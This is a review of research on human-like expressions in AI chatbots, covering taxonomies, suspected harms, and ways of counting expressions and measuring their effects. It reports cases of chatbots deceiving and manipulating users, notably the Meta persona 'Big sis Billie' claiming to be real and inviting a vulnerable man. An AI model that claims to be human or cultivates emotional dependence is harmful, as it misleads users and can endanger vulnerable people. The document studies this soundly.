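# Which human-like expressions in AI systems do the most harm, and how to measure it

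## Human-like language, its suspected harms and three unanswered questions

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize cars and storms, and they readily do the same with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which often use phrases like "I understand", "I care about you" or "I'm worried". Researchers suspect that such phrases do harm, because they can lead people to trust a program, confide in it or depend on it as they would a person. Researchers do not yet know which phrases do most of the harm.

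The standard psychological account, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), traces anthropomorphism to three things in the observer: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, how much the observer wants to explain what the other thing is doing, and how much he or she wants company. These vary from person to person, so the same sentence may strike a lonely user and a hurried one differently. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats anthropomorphism as a perception and draws no hard line between human-like wording and other wording.

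### Wording, perception and harm

Discussions of human-like AI often fail to distinguish the wording of an output, the perception it produces in a reader, and the harm that may follow, partly because some terms cover more than one of these. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) defines "anthropomorphic behaviors" as outputs that people perceive as human-like, which covers both the wording and the perception. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses "humanlikeness" for what designers put into a system and "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive. It classes both as hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm. This separation is more useful for measurement because either can occur without the other. A driver can see a sad face in headlights that no one designed as a face,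 and a user may not perceive a chatbot as human-like even if it has a human name and a chatty manner.

With the user's behaviour added as a step of its own, the parts form a causal chain:

expression → perception → behaviour → harm

DeVrio and colleagues collected this sentence from Tessa, a chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association: "I understand that you're concerned about your weight and health." The human-like expression is "I understand", which may give a reader the perception that something has grasped her situation. If advice on dieting follows, her behaviour may be to act on it without asking a doctor. This may do no harm, because the advice may be sound. Harm occurs if the advice is wrong for someone with an eating disorder and her illness gets worse. She might instead have read "I understand" as a polite formula, or felt understood and still rung her doctor.

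In a long conversation, a user's response to human-like wording can also prompt more of it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) reports that prompts asking for role-play drew more human-like wording from the systems tested. A user who already treats a chatbot as a companion may therefore receive more of the wording that encouraged them to do so.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had a fatal accident on his way to meet a woman he believed was waiting for him in New York. He had lived with cognitive difficulties since a stroke, and had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot's output included the line "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" (Harrison Dupré, *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*) and, according to the Reuters report that RNZ (2025) carried, an invitation and an address.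 The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classes the death as a direct consequence of the system's output.

The case is poor evidence about single expressions, though. A vulnerable man encountered the claim to be real, the blushing, the flirtation and the address together, and nobody can tell from the record whether he would have stayed at home if one of them had been missing. The persona was also built for intimacy, unlike a general-purpose assistant.

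In more ordinary conversations, people may see a chatbot as more human without trusting it more. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the second, they made a chatbot more human-like, and people rated it as more human, but across the whole sample they did not trust it more. Different parts of this perception may also affect trust differently. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. A reader could take Tessa's "I understand" as a sign of competence or of sympathy, and a single rating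 of how human the chatbot seemed would not distinguish the two.

### The suspected harms

The most immediate harm on DeVrio and colleagues' list is deception, in which a person believes a human is writing. Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. Considerate, fluent wording may encourage this by making the system seem more capable than it is. Emotional dependence develops when a user comes to need the system's apparent care. Unwise disclosure means sharing private matters with a company's product that feels like a confidant. Human ties may weaken if people turn to a chatbot for attention they would otherwise seek from one another. Human-like personas may also reinforce gender and racial stereotypes, for instance by pairing a woman's name with a servile tone.

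These harms probably start from different perceptions of the system. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, sort them by what the user believes about it. In their account, belief in its expertise tends to lead to over-reliance, belief in its care to dependence and disclosure, and belief in it as a friend or partner to weaker human ties and stereotyped roles. If they are right, an expression could contribute strongly to one harm and hardly at all to another.

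Much of this is argument so far. Six of the 22 studies that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed were empirical. They searched only for work with an explicit ethical analysis, so they will have missed experiments that measured effects without discussing ethics. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a wider literature and identifies 21 separate concerns, also found few studies that directly manipulated human-like framing. Both reviews also record possible benefits, such as greater ease of use and easier access to care, which could be lost if every human-like phrase were removed.

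### The argument that the subject was neglected

In a short 2024 perspective paper with no data of its own, Cheng and colleagues argued that researchers should study anthropomorphism in the development and use of AI, which they called "overlooked, understudied, and underspecified". They compared it with fairness. After researchers made unfair output a central concern, they gained clearer concepts, better tools for measuring and reducing it, and franker debate about trade-offs. Cheng and colleagues expected attention to human-like output to bring the same benefits.

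They also explained that the work would be awkward because language is made by and for people, so there is no obviously neutral version of a sentence to compare with the human-like one. Training is part of the problem. Developers commonly ask people which of several outputs they prefer and adjust the system towards the answers, without separating what suits a human speaker from what suits a machine. For example, a warm remark that would be sincere from a friend may be insincere when a program produces it. Attempts to fix the problem can also fail. Cheng and colleagues quote a chatbot's output that begins "For an AI like me, happiness is not the same". The user can tell from this that they are dealing with an AI, but the wording still suggests a self that can compare its own happiness with other people's.

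The volume of work has grown since. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, 17 of them from 2025 alone, but still found no coordinated strategy for linking specific expressions to measured outcomes. The charge of neglect now applies less to the topic than to the question of how these expressions lead to those outcomes.

### The three open questions

In 2025, DeVrio and four colleagues followed their 2024 paper with a taxonomy of 19 types of human-like expression. They also set out what nobody yet knew about these expressions.

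*Which expressions have the strongest effects?* DeVrio and colleagues ask, for example, whether expressions of morality (such as calling an act unethical) make a chatbot seem more human than expressions of embodiment (such as describing the taste of a pizza). Intuition may be a bad guide. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 users what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5 percent the speed of its responses, while fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics, so participants had no claims of consciousness to react to, and the result does not show that such claims have little effect.

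*What happens when several expressions occur together?* They usually do, and DeVrio and colleagues describe a case where the combined effect is unclear. A chatbot's output may contain both signs of intelligence ("I can think logically") and an admission of limits ("I'm not quite sure"). The admission might counteract the impression of a mind by reminding the reader that the system is a fallible machine, or it might intensify that impression, since knowing the limits of one's own knowledge is very human. Plain denials raise the same problem. "I'm just a language model!" distances the system from humanity but also suggests that it can reflect on what it is.

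DeVrio and colleagues note that expressions of uncertainty may help people avoid relying on a wrong answer, but may also persuade them that the system is a good judge of its own limits. The same phrase could therefore make a system seem more human and reduce over-reliance, or make users too confident in whatever the system does not flag as uncertain.

*How do applications, contexts and users change the result?* DeVrio and colleagues suggest that claims to have a body might seem human-like almost anywhere, while moral language might matter more in emotionally charged conversations. Cheng and colleagues had already noted that, depending on the setting, readers sometimes take an expression of uncertainty for human wavering and sometimes for machine-like objectivity. According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a human-like cue works well when it fits the system's real abilities, the stakes of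 the task and the user's cultural norms. When it doesn't, the same cue can produce over-trust or manipulation. Any answer to the first two questions may therefore depend on the setting in which it was obtained. For example, a ranking of expressions based on people chatting about recipes may not hold for people asking about chest pain.

The first two questions, as DeVrio and colleagues phrase them, are mostly about which wording makes a system seem more human. They treat harm as a further line of inquiry, asking, for example, which expressions lead people to overestimate what a system can do. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' result on trust is a reason not to assume that the most human-sounding phrase is also the most harmful.

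### Randomization, effect size and confidence intervals

Answering any of these questions takes a few statistical ideas, including randomization. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Freire and colleagues review, studied 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found that people who used it for companionship had lower well-being. The chatbot may have made them unhappy, or they may have turned to it because they were already unhappy. A randomized experiment can separate these explanations because chance decides who gets which version of a system. Each group then has roughly the same mix of lonely, trusting and sceptical people, so the researcher can attribute a difference in outcomes to the version.

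In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared four versions of a chatbot among 2,400 people. One of the two features they varied combined a human name, an emoji, an informal tone and a changing response speed. Such an experiment cannot show which of these items caused an effect. Experimenters can also randomly assign wording but not perceptions, so it is easier to prove that an expression changed behaviour than to prove that it did so by making the system seem human.

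An effect size tells how large a difference is. The commonest measure in this field, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one, a small effect by convention (d = 0.25). If message counts follow a bell curve, the average user of the most human-like version sent more messages than about 60 percent of users of the least human-like one. The researchers also measured trust by how many points people gave the chatbot in a game with real incentives, and found practically no difference (d = 0.002).

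On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, the most human-like version scored 0.386 points higher than the plainest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.251 to 0.522. The interval indicates how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval lies well above zero, so luck in the choice of participants is a poor explanation for the result.

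An interval that includes zero is harder to interpret, because the expression may have no effect or the study may have had too few people to detect one. A report of "no significant effect" does not distinguish the two. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test on their trust results, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size. They ruled out a difference of d = 0.20 or more in either direction for everyday conversations on harmless topics. With over a billion people using such systems, a smaller effect could still do damage.

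## Identifying and counting human-like expressions in model output

Before testing whether an expression does harm, researchers have to define what counts as an instance of it. They also need to know how often it occurs, since a mildly harmful phrase in every second reply may do more damage than a worse one that rarely appears. "Human-like" is too loose a label for this, because two people reading the same conversation could mark quite different sentences. Researchers have therefore divided it into narrower categories and, more recently, used language models to count instances of each.

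### A taxonomy from conversations that made news

DeVrio and colleagues started from conversations that had already struck somebody as human-like or harmful. They searched research papers, news articles and social media for English-language examples, such as a report that credited Microsoft's Bing Chat with a personality. From each source they took single turns, each consisting of a user's message and the system's exact reply. They worked through the sources in batches of ten and stopped when they found no new types of expression. By then they had 50 sources, 395 cases and 3,954 annotations, about ten per reply.

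At least two of the five researchers annotated each reply, marking anything a reader might take as human-like. They then grouped the annotations and compared the groups with categories from earlier research. The table lists the 19 resulting types, each with an example from a real system's output.

| Type | What the wording suggests about the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | It thinks, understands or remembers | "I find myself pondering questions" |
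| Self-assessment | It can judge its own abilities and mistakes | "My previous response was an error on my part" |
| Self-awareness and identity | It has a self | "I think I am human at my core" |
| Self-comparison | It sees itself in relation to others | "nobody is exactly like me" |
| Personality | It has character traits | "I'm being honest and gossipy" |
| Perspectives | It has opinions or wants | "I desire to learn more about the world" |
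| Relationships | It can form social ties | "You are one of my favorite users" |
| Reciprocation | It returns the user's feelings or style | "I trust you and I like you too!" |
| Pretense and authenticity | Its behaviour hides or matches an inner state | "I'm pretending to be Bing" |
| Emotions | It has feelings | "I can feel happy, sad, angry" |
| Intention | It has aims and plans | "I try to be respectful and polite" |
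| Morality | It can judge right and wrong or take blame | "It's not good to be mean" |
| Conventionality | It knows and follows social rules | "that's against my rules" |
| (Dis)agreeableness | It complies with the user or opposes them | "Why are you so stubborn?" |
| Vulnerability | It can be hurt or afraid | "I felt hurt and angry" |
| Right to privacy | It has private information to protect | "he violated my trust and privacy" |
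| Anticipation, recall and change | It is aware of past and future | "I'm always learning and improving" |
| Embodiment | It has a body | "I sit quietly for a while every day" |
| Deliberate language manipulation | It chooses its style | "Whatcha up to?" |

The researchers also offer five "guiding lenses", or broad things to look for in a text: signs of internal states, social positioning, material existence, autonomy and communication skills. One type of expression can fit several lenses. For instance, a claim to privacy suggests both internal states and some autonomy.

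The taxonomy is a good guide to which expressions can occur but a poor guide to which are common, because people publish conversations that are odd or alarming. Fifteen of the 50 sources concern Bing Chat and seven concern Replika, a companion app. DeVrio and colleagues acknowledge that such public and often high-profile cases may not cover every kind of expression. We also can't use them to estimate how often a general-purpose system claims to be hurt.

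### A second list from ordinary ChatGPT output

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* starts from more routine material. The researchers drew 1,000 random ChatGPT responses from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, and another 1,000 that contained words such as "I", "my" and "you". They also wrote 100 prompts to draw out human-like behaviour from four older OpenAI models and added the responses. Two coders identified 17 behaviours in five groups, settling their disagreements by discussion.

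| Group | Behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating inner experience | Reasoning and judgement; cognitive process; embodiment; moral reasoning | "I think the prompt" |
| Social relational framing | Connection-building; conversational tactics; etiquette and boundaries | "I apologize for the confusion" |
| Autonomy and agency | Decision-making; intention and motivation; claims to rights and autonomy | "I made several changes to" |
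| Identity and framing | Awareness; distinctive personal elements; relationship and service framing; self-referential language | "I also have my own style of interpretation." |
| Emotion and affect | Enthusiasm and positivity; empathy and sympathy; affective framing | "Glad you enjoyed it!" |

Most of these behaviours have a counterpart in the longer taxonomy, but the examples are much milder, mainly apologies, offers of help and refusals. None corresponds to vulnerability. Offering service, which DeVrio and colleagues treat as a form of agreeableness, has its own category in the shorter list. The two lists probably differ in these ways because they draw on different sources.

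Some of the coding is very broad. The phrase "I see", at the start of an answer about a blocked website, counts as embodiment because seeing requires a body, though few users can have read it that way. Prompts written to elicit human-like behaviour cause a different problem. One prompt told the model that it had just landed its dream job and asked it to describe the excitement, and the coders classed the euphoric reply as simulated enthusiasm. But a user who asks for a performance has less reason to believe the system feels joy than one who gets an unprompted "I'm so happy for you". Coders have to read the user's message as well as the reply to decide whether the words are presented as the system's own or as a character's.

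This study can't supply frequencies either. Half of the WildChat sample consists of responses that the researchers picked because they contained personal pronouns.

### One apology, eight types

Bing Chat once turned down a request with the words "Sorry! That's on me, I can't give a response to that right now." Under DeVrio and colleagues' definitions, a coder could mark it as follows:

- "Sorry!" expresses an *emotion* if the reader takes it as sincere. It is also polite (*agreeableness*), follows a social norm (*conventionality*) and uses an exclamation mark for emphasis (*language manipulation*).
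- "That's on me" accepts blame (*morality*) and admits a failure (*self-assessment*).
- "I" and "me" refer to a self (*self-awareness and identity*).
- "I can't give a response" states a limit, which is *self-assessment* again. It also refuses the user, which is the disagreeable side of *(dis)agreeableness*.
- "Right now" implies that things may be different later (*anticipation, recall and change*).

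The number of types of human-like expression in a reply is a poor measure of how human it seems. Bing Chat's apology, a routine refusal, fits eight of the 19 types, so it would score higher than another system's claim "I am, in fact, a person", which fits only two or three.

Overlap between types also makes it harder to trace effects. An experimenter who deletes "Sorry!" removes up to four types at once and cannot tell which of them mattered. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* has a shorter list with the same problem. It uses a refusal beginning "As an AI language model, I cannot promote or indulge" as an example of a claim to autonomy in one place and of self-referential language in another.

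### Using models to label models

Five researchers can annotate a few hundred replies by hand, but comparing several systems may require annotating hundreds of thousands. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, automated this with a tool called AnthroBench. They chose 14 behaviours from earlier research and wrote 120 opening questions meant to elicit them, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A model then adapted each question to eight everyday scenarios, two each in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, to produce 960 openings.

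Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played the user. It sent an opening message and continued the conversation until the tested model had replied five times. Each tested model produced 4,800 replies in total. Three judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, then checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, one at a time. For each behaviour, the judges received a definition and only examples of messages that did not show it, because adding examples that did had led to more false positives in pilot runs. Each judge gave a short explanation and a yes or no. The researchers ran each judge three times on each question, took its most frequent answer, and counted a behaviour as present if at least two of the three judges answered yes. The fourteenth behaviour, use of first-person pronouns, needed no judge because a program can search for the words.

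The four models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) are all from 2024, so the results are dated, and relationship-seeking has trended upward across 100 models. The four behaved similarly. Relationship-building, which includes empathy and validation, was the most common category, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour.

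For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test with a single question would have missed them. If a rare behaviour had the same small chance of appearing in each of five turns, about 80 percent of its first appearances would fall in turns two to five, so this pattern does not show that the models became more human-like as conversations went on. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like behaviour was more likely in a reply when the previous reply contained it. The earlier behaviour may lead to the later behaviour, or some conversations may be more likely to produce it throughout.

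To test whether the counts match what people perceive, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show all the behaviours and the other to show none. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4.00 and the second 3.25. In random pairings of one participant from each group, the participant from the first group gave the higher rating about 70 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Participants also wrote a description of their chatbot, and those who had used the first version more often chose language that fits a "he" or "she" better than an "it".

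This is good evidence that the 14 behaviours together affect perception. But the researchers varied them all at once, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did with their chatbot's name, emoji and tone, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single behaviour.

### How far to trust the judges

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their judges with human raters on 924 replies, with three raters for each. On most behaviours, the judges agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another. This is weaker evidence of accuracy for behaviours on which the human raters agreed little. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.62 for claims to a personal history and only 0.11 for empathy. The judges' precision, roughly the share of their labels that the human majority confirmed, was 0.91 for personal history and 0.64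 for empathy.

People can tell whether a reply mentions a childhood, but they find it much harder to tell whether "That sounds stressful" shows empathy or is just a conventional phrase. Unfortunately, the most common category in the results, relationship-building, includes empathy and relatability, the two behaviours that the judges labelled least accurately.

A high accuracy figure can also mislead when a behaviour is rare. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) labelled about 1.1 million replies for nine of the AnthroBench behaviours. The replies came from three smaller open models answering questions people had asked on Reddit. Two human annotators checked 150 labels for each behaviour and found the judge 94 to 100 percent accurate on all but validation, where they found it 83 and 87 percent accurate. But if almost no reply claims a friendship with the user, a judge that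 always answers "absent" will be almost perfectly accurate. The annotators also saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was right, which may have swayed them.

Pawar and colleagues left out claims to a body, on the grounds that nobody can verify physical participation from text. That seems a mistake when counting expressions, which only requires checking whether the text claims, for example, that the system ate a pizza. Ibrahim and colleagues' judges reached a precision of 0.88 to 0.92 on the three bodily behaviours, far higher than on empathy, which Pawar and colleagues kept.

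The choice of judge can even change a study's conclusions, as *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of eight newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 played users who, in some conditions, increasingly treated the chatbot as a person in conversations of up to 12 turns. Two judges scored how far each reply went along with this, from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (active reinforcement). The main judge's average scores for acceptance of human qualities ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.83 for an older, fast version of xAI's Grok. This spread is much wider than the one Ibrahim and colleagues saw among 2024 models, but *CoMPASS* put models under deliberate pressure and used a different measure.

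The two judges ranked the eight models in almost the same order on overall reinforcement, but they disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons about whether pressure had significantly raised a model's score. The main judge, also Claude Sonnet 4, gave 52 percent of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 9 percent and scored most replies as neutral. GPT-5.2's scores therefore started higher and had less room to rise. Singh and colleagues conclude that the order of the models is reliable but the size of the differences is not. The same caution applies to a statement such as "this model shows empathy in 60 percent of replies", because a stricter judge could halve the figure even if the model stayed the same.

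Earlier counts did not compare models with people. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) did, applying the AnthroBench definitions to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the people on empathy and validation. The size of the gap is uncertain because three of the eight models also served as the judges, and the human and model conversations covered different topics. But if the result holds, "human-like" is an odd name for these categories, since a system that validates the user in nearly every reply does so more often than people do.

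### Scoring tone with a single number

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, took a different approach, which needs neither categories nor judges. Their score, HumT (for "human-like tone"), depends on how naturally a text follows the words "he said" or "she said" as opposed to "it said". They put each phrase in front of the text and use GPT-2, an early language model, to compute the probability of the result:

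HumT(s) = log [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ]

Here s is the first 300 characters of the text, and each P is an average over 100 computations. "Hello!" gets a positive score because in GPT-2's training data people are much more likely than things to say it, while a string of computer code gets a negative score. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 0.69 means that the human versions together are about twice as probable as the other version.

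As a check on the scores, four students who knew the project labelled samples of text as human-like or not. They agreed with one another fairly well, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average. Pronouns, especially "I", and warm language were most closely associated with high scores, while analytical language and long words were associated with low scores.

Human-written answers scored higher than models' answers to the same prompts. This does not contradict Kwok and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because the two methods measure different things. A reply can validate the user in every paragraph and still sound impersonal.

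Cheng and colleagues link the score to harm through other scores built the same way. To measure social closeness, for example, they compare phrases such as "My friend said" with "The stranger said". Across the datasets, they found that human-like tone correlated with closeness (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation), low social status (0.80), and, less strongly, femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45). They link closeness and warmth to over-reliance and dependence, and femininity combined with low status to stereotypes. Some of the correlation may come from the method, since all the scores use the same model and nearly the same formula. The scores also don't measure what happened to users.

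The researchers also examined several large datasets in which people had chosen between two replies. People tended to prefer the less human-like reply, except in response to greetings. The differences were small, at most about 4 percent (in PRISM), and preferences don't measure harm.

A single score is easy to compute and compare across systems. But researchers can't use it to identify which expression to remove, and it covers only the opening of a long reply. Adding "I'll miss you" to the end of two pages of tax advice, for example, would not change the score.

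Small technical choices also affect the results. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes a related score, computed by hiding the first "I" in a sentence and having a model judge whether "he", "she" or "it" would fit the gap. If a sentence has no "I", the program adds "The" and a gap at the front. This makes the sentence look more machine-like because it favours "it", which has grammatical uses that "he" and "she" lack. The program did this to 99 percent of sentences from a system restricted to impersonal language and 77 percent of those from the unrestricted system, so part of the measured improvement came from the template.

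Some researchers combine methods in the hope that their weaknesses differ. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) uses pronoun counts, HumT and a judge model that labels whether the system gave the moral verdict the user asked for. The study treats giving a verdict as a human-like act, whatever the wording. The judge matched human labels 87 percent of the time, but the two people who wrote those labels agreed only moderately with each other.

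### Denials and other languages

The methods disagree most clearly about sentences in which a system denies being human. DeVrio and colleagues count "I'm just a language model!" as a human-like expression, and *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* classifies "I don't have a personal name like a human" under awareness. The automated methods tend to treat such denials as machine-like. Ibrahim and colleagues let their less human-like chatbot tell users that it was just a language model. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, answering "how old are you?" with "I am an AI and do not have a physical form" scores as less human-like than answering "i am 30 years old". Adding a disclaimer to every reply could therefore raise the count under one method and lower it under another.

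Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study found the chatbot with the denials less human-like. But that chatbot also avoided "I", empathy and everything else on the list, so the denials may have had no effect, or even made it seem slightly more human-like.

Nearly all this work is in English. DeVrio and colleagues note that reading and writing standard American English probably shaped what they marked, and Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-2. Pawar and colleagues used questions from forums about seven countries, but fewer than 1,000 of the 1.1 million replies were in a language other than English. Translating a list of expressions would not be enough, because the same expression can come across differently in different cultures. According to *Humanizing Machines*, "maybe" comes across as polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans.

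### The objection that all language is human

DeVrio and colleagues object that all language is human, so every reply has human traces and none can serve as a zero point for measurement. This objection also applies to their own taxonomy.

They also worry that calling emotional language more human may imply that people who use less of it are less human. Listeners tend to hear dominant groups' speech as standard and other speech as different. A developer who removes "human-like" wording may therefore remove features of some group's speech and teach users that what remains is the normal way to write. Cheng and colleagues accept the point and say that their score describes broad social patterns, not how individuals speak. Still, someone who writes in a dry, analytical style would get a low HumT score, so their prose would carry the unpleasant label "less human-like."

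The objection rules out an absolute scale of humanness, but it is much weaker against counting specific claims. A researcher can report that a chatbot claimed to have had a childhood in 2 percent of its replies without ranking anyone's speech, and the claim is false whoever reads it. Politeness, slang and warmth are harder because they make no claim that anyone could check, and calling them human-like only records how particular readers reacted. For these, a researcher can label the wording itself ("apologizes", "uses the user's name") without calling it human-like.

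## Choosing which harm to measure and how

Researchers need to measure the harm that human-like expressions do, not just count the expressions, but most of the suspected harms are slow, rare or private. Few people in an experiment will lose money or fall ill because of a chatbot, and no ethics committee would approve a study designed to make that happen. Researchers therefore measure a proxy for the harm, such as a trust rating instead of losses from bad advice. The choice of proxy can determine which expressions appear most harmful. For example, a warm tone might look like a chatbot's most harmful feature in a study of attachment but make no difference in a study of wrong advice.

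### Lists of possible harms

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, trace the near-term harms to two mechanisms, trust and emotional attachment. They are concerned about trust that comes from feeling close to a system, not trust that matches what it can do, because closeness is no evidence of competence. People who trust a system this way may tell it things they would normally tell only a friend or partner, and a sympathetic reply can lead them to disclose more. Attachment gives the system, and the company behind it, influence over what the user thinks and feels.

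Akbulut and colleagues derive five harms from these mechanisms:

- Users lose control of private information.
- They become open to manipulation, or defer so much to a beloved companion that they lose autonomy even if nobody meant to manipulate them.
- They over-rely on the system, for instance in a mental health crisis.
- They feel betrayed when a supposed friend produces nonsense.
- They feel responsible for the system's well-being, and give up time and effort to meet needs it does not have.

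The paper also describes three harms to society that it calls hypothetical. People may abandon difficult human relationships for easy artificial ones, settle into beliefs that a flattering assistant never challenges, or end up dissatisfied with companionship that can't be mutual.

Freire and colleagues sort their 21 concerns into five overlapping groups. The table gives some examples from each.

| Group | What goes wrong | Examples |
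|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | People misjudge what the system knows | Unwarranted trust; accepting answers with little scrutiny |
| Affective | People's feelings are misplaced | Over-attachment; misplaced empathy; manipulation through apparent affection |
| Human agency | People lose control of their decisions or skills | Decisions swayed by flattery; loss of cognitive skills |
| Normative | People misplace blame, duties or rights | Blaming "the AI" for a company's failure; calls for machine rights |
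| Societal and institutional | Organisations and the public misjudge AI | Political manipulation; weaker human oversight |

The groups show where each problem mainly occurs. They carry no information about how common or how serious it is.

In late 2023, Díaz and colleagues held seven focus groups with 30 US technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, writers and policy analysts. The workers meant at least five things by "humanlike": a responsive back-and-forth, the ability to handle ordinary conversational questions, output that reads as if a person wrote it, success at tasks that normally require a person, and their own habit of seeing personality in things. They described six hazards: extra work, misplaced trust, believable fakes, worse user experience and social interaction, unequal knowledge of AI, and the replacement of workers.

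Díaz and colleagues mapped the kinds of human-likeness to the six hazards and to anthropomorphism, which they treated as a seventh. Several of the clearest links in the workers' accounts start from the output. Fluent text makes errors harder to notice, which leads to misplaced trust. Realistic output also makes forgeries harder to detect, and one policy analyst had left a job because she could not keep up with the volume of fake identity documents. A forged passport can work whether or not anyone attributes a mind to the program that made it, so a study that measured only how human a chatbot seemed would miss this harm.

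The workers noticed different problems depending on their jobs. Policy workers made 27 of the 35 remarks about abuse and fraud, while machine-learning engineers talked more about accuracy. Engineers usually design the evaluations, so a company may measure the harms its engineers notice. Thirty people's opinions can't establish that any link on the map is real, but they are useful for forming hypotheses, especially about people who never use the system.

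### Ratings of human-likeness

Researchers often begin with questionnaires. *From robots to chatbots* lists the Godspeed questionnaire and mind-perception questionnaires as common ways to assess how people perceive artificial agents. The table shows part of the Godspeed questionnaire and two other widely used instruments.

| Instrument | Sample items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed anthropomorphism scale | Fake–natural; machinelike–humanlike; unconscious–conscious | Average of five word pairs, each rated from 1 to 5 |
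| Trust-in-automation scale | "I am wary of the system"; "The system has integrity"; "I can trust the system" | Average of twelve statements rated from 1 to 7, after reversing the five distrustful ones |
| Short UCLA loneliness scale | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | Sum of three answers, each from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often) |

The Godspeed questionnaire was made for robots. One of its five anthropomorphism pairs is "moving rigidly–moving elegantly", which makes little sense for text. The other four mix impressions of style with a belief about whether the chatbot is conscious. Suppose one user gives a chatbot 5 for natural, humanlike and lifelike but 1 for conscious, while another gives it 4, 4 and 3 but 5 for conscious. Both average 4, but the first user thinks the chatbot writes well but has no inner life, while the second thinks it is aware. If these two beliefs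 lead to different harms, the average can't predict either harm well.

Mind-perception questionnaires partly address this problem by separating agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pleasure and pain. The distinction matters for advice, because Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who attributed more intelligence to an AI tended to follow its advice more, while those who attributed more feeling to it tended to follow its advice less.

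Even a good rating of perceived human-likeness is two causal steps away from harm. Researchers sometimes use correlations between the steps to infer harm, but this is unreliable. If one study finds a correlation of 0.5 between perceived human-likeness and trust, and another finds 0.5 between trust and following wrong advice, the correlation between human-likeness and following wrong advice could be anything from −0.5 to 1. A study of this harm therefore has to measure whether people follow wrong advice.

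### Belief that a system is conscious

People disagree about whether a mistaken belief in a chatbot's consciousness is itself a harm. Marchegiani's argument, as Freire and colleagues describe it, would count it as one. She argues that conversations with AI are likely to give users false beliefs about its human-like attributes. Users then apply social rules that don't fit a program, and their actions stop reflecting what they intend. On this view, the false belief undermines autonomy, so a questionnaire that detects that belief comes close to detecting the harm.

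The argument is weakest in the step from false belief to lost autonomy. Someone may believe that a chatbot enjoys chess and still play as they would have anyway. It seems more reasonable to count the belief as a harm only when it changes what people do in a way that leaves them worse off. Laestadius and colleagues found examples of this in 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for Replika. Some users treated the chatbot as having feelings and needs, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts can't show how common this is, because they come only from people who chose to post.

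Users' belief that an AI is conscious looks like a poor proxy for over-reliance. Freire and colleagues report that Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found no positive association between believing ChatGPT is conscious and accepting its advice. The belief may better indicate misplaced duty, the harm that Laestadius and colleagues described.

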